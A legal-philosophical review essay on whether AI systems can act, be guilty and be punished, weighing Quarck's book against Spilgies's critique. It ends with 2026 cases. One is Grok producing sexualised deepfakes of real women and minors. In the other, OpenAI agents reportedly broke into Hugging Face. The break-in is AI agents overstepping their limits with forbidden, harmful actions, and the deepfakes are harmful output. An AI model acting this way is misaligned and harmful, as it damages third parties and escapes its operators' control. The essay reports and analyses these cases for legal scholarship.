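Quarck holds that action requires conduct that an observer can interpret as directed at a goal, but that the agent need not be human. He denies that companies can act, and so gives up the analogy to companies on which many supporters of robot liability rely. Spilgies objects that Quarck's definitions guarantee his conclusion, because he defines strong AI as autonomous and autonomy as including intentional conduct. The conclusion therefore rests on a definition when it should rest on evidence about actual systems.

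Quarck has more trouble with guilt. In a 2020 article he had adopted the functional concept of guilt. In the book he prefers a version of the normative concept, under which it is enough that agents experience themselves as free and that their freedom is possible. He accepts that a demonstrably determined AI system could not be guilty, but simply assumes that autonomous robots are not determined. If developers have stored a program's inputs and random numbers, they can in principle run it again and reproduce its decision, which nobody can do with a human being. The machines Quarck wants to hold liable may therefore be the agents whose determination is easiest to demonstrate. He could avoid the problem by adopting the compatibilism of Erhardt and Mona, whose work he cites, but he would then have to drop the condition that a guilty agent must not be demonstrably determined.

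Spilgies mainly objects that Quarck treats guilt both as an inner fact and as something society ascribes. Judges who infer from a stabbing that the attacker meant to kill may be wrong about the attacker's mind, but if guilt consists in society's verdict, there is no separate fact for society to be wrong about. Quarck says that observers ascribe the relevant states, but he also requires real abilities, namely awareness of consequences and the capacity to weigh options. He fears that without this requirement, even a simple chat program could become a legal person just because people tend to credit it with understanding, which is known as the Eliza effect.

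Spilgies goes too far in considering only a purely factual or a purely social account of guilt logically defensible. When German courts apply § 20 of the Criminal Code, they combine a psychiatric finding with a judgement about how much self-control the law may demand. A theory of machine guilt could likewise require both certain abilities and social recognition. Anyone proposing such a theory would have to specify which abilities are necessary, how to test for them and what happens when a system meets only one of the two requirements. Quarck leaves the threshold for strong AI to a future panel of experts from several disciplines.

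Quarck's account of punishment is the least consistent part of the book. He expects reprogramming to have the "maximum effect" as special prevention, more than rehabilitation achieves with human beings. Spilgies points out that Quarck treats AI systems as programmable here and when he dismisses catastrophic scenarios, but as unpredictable and undetermined when he argues for liability and guilt. Spilgies is right about the inconsistency, but he overstates it when he says that nobody can reprogram an inherently unpredictable system. Developers regularly retrain models whose individual outputs they cannot predict.

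Reprogramming as a punishment also raises the question of rights. Spilgies notes that in 2013 Sascha Ziemann made constitutional objections to the same sanction, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias had proposed. Rewriting an e-person's character by court order is harder to justify the more closely the e-person resembles a human offender. Quarck sees less of a problem, perhaps because he does not want to treat e-persons as the equals of human beings.

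At the end of his book, Quarck doubts whether a sanction against AI would be a criminal punishment at all. An AI system might be a member of society but not an equal one, so the reproach would carry less weight. He then considers measures or an entirely new kind of sanction. Spilgies sees this as the book's central contradiction, because Quarck argues for criminal liability but ends with a response that doesn't require guilt. Both recent arguments for punishing AI, Quarck's and Möllenbeck's, end with a sanction that is not, or may not be, a punishment.

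### The Grok and Hugging Face cases of 2026

Legal practice in 2026 focused on people and companies. Within a few days it became clear that Grok, the AI tool built into the social network X, was producing and spreading sexualised deepfakes of real women and minors on a mass scale. In *KI ohne Verantwortung?*, Beck and Nussbaum (2026) argue that this was more than misconduct by individuals, because a single platform had the power to design the tool, generate the images and distribute them. They ask how far criminal law reaches the platform's operator and Elon Musk, its central decision-maker.

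The second is closer to the cases Möllenbeck and Quarck have in mind. California sued OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The premise that learning systems leave nobody to blame is doubtful here, because a company may be able to foresee the general kind of harm even if it could not have predicted the particular attack.

Both cases show that when an AI system causes harm, lawyers pursue those who control it, can pay and can change how it works. The cases do not settle whether a machine could be guilty. Neither German nor Californian law recognises an AI system as a defendant, so lawyers would have pursued people and companies whatever the systems were capable of.

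The Hugging Face attack also shows how hard it would be to identify a machine offender. Kızılırmak had warned that software, unlike human beings, can be copied, divided and recombined. If several agents ran on the same model, a prosecutor would have to decide whether to charge each agent or the model.

Quarck would probably count a break-in as action if it served a goal. Erhardt and Mona probably would too, if the agents also had some grasp of its social consequences. Guilt would require evidence that the agents could recognise the break-in as unlawful and act on that insight.
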